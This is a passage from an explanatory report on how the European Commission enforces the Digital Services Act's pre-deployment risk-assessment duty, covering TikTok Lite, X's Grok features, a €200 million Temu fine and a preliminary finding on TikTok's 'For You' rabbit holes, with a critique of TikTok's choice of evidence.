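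The European Commission applied the duty to assess risks before deployment to TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024 without submitting an assessment. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, the Commission demanded one within 24 hours. It opened proceedings when TikTok did not comply, and TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. TikTok promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU, and in August the Commission made that promise binding, according to its announcement *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The Commission closed the case in 105 days without a fine.

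A larger case concerns X's use of Grok. In January 2026 the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had submitted a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended an older investigation to cover X's planned switch to a Grok-based recommender (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). In early December, Vergnolle wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that the outcome was still pending and that none of X's three annual assessments had covered Grok.

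The Commission has also fined a shopping platform for relying on weak evidence. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), it objected that Temu had used general information about its industry instead of evidence, including testing, about its own service. It also found that Temu had not properly assessed how its recommenders could spread illegal products. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, this was the second fine under the Act and the largest at that point.

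In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It objected to how TikTok had assessed and mitigated "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. TikTok can still contest the finding.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, identifies a failure of construct validity in TikTok's own assessment. TikTok's main safeguard spaces out similar videos that break no rules, but its evidence for the remaining risk included the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. The number of removals doesn't measure whether users still get five videos in a row on the same theme. An evaluator could measure this before release by counting such sequences under the old and new policies in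 a shadow run.

Adjusting one weight would probably rarely count as critical under Article 34, but introducing a new objective for a platform's main feed plausibly could. The Commission's conclusions about X's Grok-based recommender may clarify the threshold.
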